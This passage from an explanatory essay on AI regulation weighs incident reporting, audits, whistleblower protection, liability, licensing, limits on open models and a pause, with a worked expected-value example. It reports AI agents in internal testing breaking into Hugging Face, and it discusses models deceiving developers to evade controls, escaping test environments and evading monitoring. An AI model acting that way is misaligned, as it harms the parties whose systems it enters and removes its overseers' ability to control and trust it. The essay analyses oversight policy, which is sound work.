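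Companies may have a legal reason to prefer a statute. The signers promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A law that set the standards for everyone would leave competitors less to arrange among themselves.

### Harm before release

Many product laws apply only once a company sells or releases something. This works well for products such as toasters, which seldom injure anyone before they are sold. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a rule triggered by release would not have covered them. Companies also use unreleased models for their own programming and research, often with access to valuable code and computers.

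*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes three gaps in the rules for AI models that companies use internally. A law's scope may be unclear, fixed requirements may not suit a system that developers keep changing, and regulators can't reliably find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

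Some American measures cover what happens inside the companies. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The White House accord covers training as well as deployment, but it is voluntary. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. But a voluntary scheme that the president ordered in June 2026 examines frontier models just before public release, which would be too late to prevent a break-in during testing.

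The definition of an incident matters as much as the timing. Under SB 53, an incident usually counts as critical only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this adds to catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. No one was hurt in the July break-in, so a company's lawyers might argue that the company need not report a similar one. A reporting law would be more useful if it covered every escape from a test environment and every unauthorised entry into someone else's systems.

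### Sorting the measures

| Measure | If the extreme risk is negligible | If the extreme risk is serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Helps companies avoid each other's failures | Gives early warning of escapes and deception |
| Outside audits | Find security flaws, and bias if auditors look for it | Test safeguards, unless the model can fool the tests |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes hidden defects and false claims | Exposes dangers that outsiders can't see |
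| Product liability | Compensates victims and rewards care | Can't compensate for a catastrophe |
| Licensing | Delays useful products and favors large companies | Could stop a dangerous model, if regulators can recognise one |
| Limits on open models | Reduce competition and outside research | Prevent the spread of copies that nobody could recall |
| A pause | Delays AI's benefits | Buys time, if rivals stop too |

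Incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection serve both aims and impose relatively little burden. Whistleblower protection is perhaps the easiest to defend. Jacob Coxon could afford to give up his Anthropic shares and speak publicly, but many employees couldn't, and threatening to sue them doesn't show that a company has nothing to hide. The main burden is investigating complaints that turn out to be wrong.

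The value of an audit depends on who does it. Laws that California passed in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder for companies to hire one that never finds problems. Auditors also need to be able to look for more than one kind of harm. A test for dangerous biological knowledge won't show that a model ranks job applicants by race, so if people worried about catastrophe and people worried about ordinary risks agree only on "audits", one group may still get none of the testing it wanted.

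Liability mostly helps with ordinary AI risks. It lets injured people claim compensation and gives companies a reason to be careful before anyone writes detailed rules. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it may be hard to prove what caused the harm, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. Liability also works least well for the largest losses, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

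Licensing is harder to classify because it could mean simple registration or a government veto over every new model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Someone who thinks the extreme risk is negligible might accept the duty of care and reject the power to block. A legislator should therefore judge the parts of such a bill separately, even if she has only one vote on the whole.

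The two views disagree most clearly about open models. If AI is a normal technology, releasing them widely spreads power and lets outsiders look for flaws. But if a dangerous system could escape human control, releasing it for anyone to copy would be reckless. This conflict may be less urgent than it looks, because the AI Futures Project expects company-controlled models to become dangerous long before open ones and is happy to focus on the company-controlled models. A law could apply first to the most capable models, whoever builds them, and leave small open models alone.

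### When the probability matters again

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a legislator could express the net benefit of each measure as a single number. "Negligible" means practically no chance of an extreme scenario, and "serious" means a substantial chance, say 10%.

| Measure | Net benefit if the risk is negligible | Net benefit if the risk is serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | +2 | +5 |
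| Outside audits | +1 | +20 |
| A pause | −100 | +200 |

She can compare the measures by expected value. If she assigns probability *p* to the risk being serious, reporting is worth 2 + 3*p*, audits are worth 1 + 19*p*, and a pause is worth −100 + 300*p*.

| Credence that the risk is serious | Reporting | Audits | A pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2.1 | 1.4 | −94 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 | −70 |
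| 30% | 2.9 | 6.7 | −10 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 10.5 | 50 |

Requiring audits is better than requiring reporting when her credence is above about 6%, and a pause is better than audits when it is above about 36%. But she seldom has to choose between reporting and audits, because a law can require both. Both have positive value in either case, so each is better than doing nothing, whatever her credence. Two legislators with credences of 1% and 90% can vote for both measures without discussing that difference, but they would have to discuss it if the bill were for a pause.

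The 36% is her credence that the risk is serious, not her p(doom). A serious risk here means a 10% chance of an extreme scenario, so her p(doom) at that point would be 36% of 10%, or 3.6%. A reader with a p(doom) of 4% shouldn't conclude that she ought to support a pause, because the answer depends on the invented benefits.

Small changes to those benefits move the threshold a lot. If rivals abroad kept working and the pause achieved only half as much in the serious case (+100), she would need a credence of about 56% to prefer it to audits. If the rivals cancelled out the whole gain, no credence would be high enough. If the pause were short and lost only 20 in the negligible case, the threshold would fall to about 10%. Two people who agree on the odds can therefore disagree about a pause, perhaps because they disagree about whether China would join it.

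A law could also authorise a pause that starts only if specified warning signs appear, such as agents that evade monitoring for long periods. Suppose that if the risk is negligible, there is a 2% chance of a false alarm triggering the pause, for an average loss of 2. If the risk is serious, suppose the signs appear in time in half of cases, for an average gain of 100. This option would then be better than an immediate pause at any credence in serious risk below about 49%, and better than doing nothing at any credence above about 2%. It would work only if somebody was watching for the signs and had to report them, so it would depend on the audits and incident reports that are worth having anyway.
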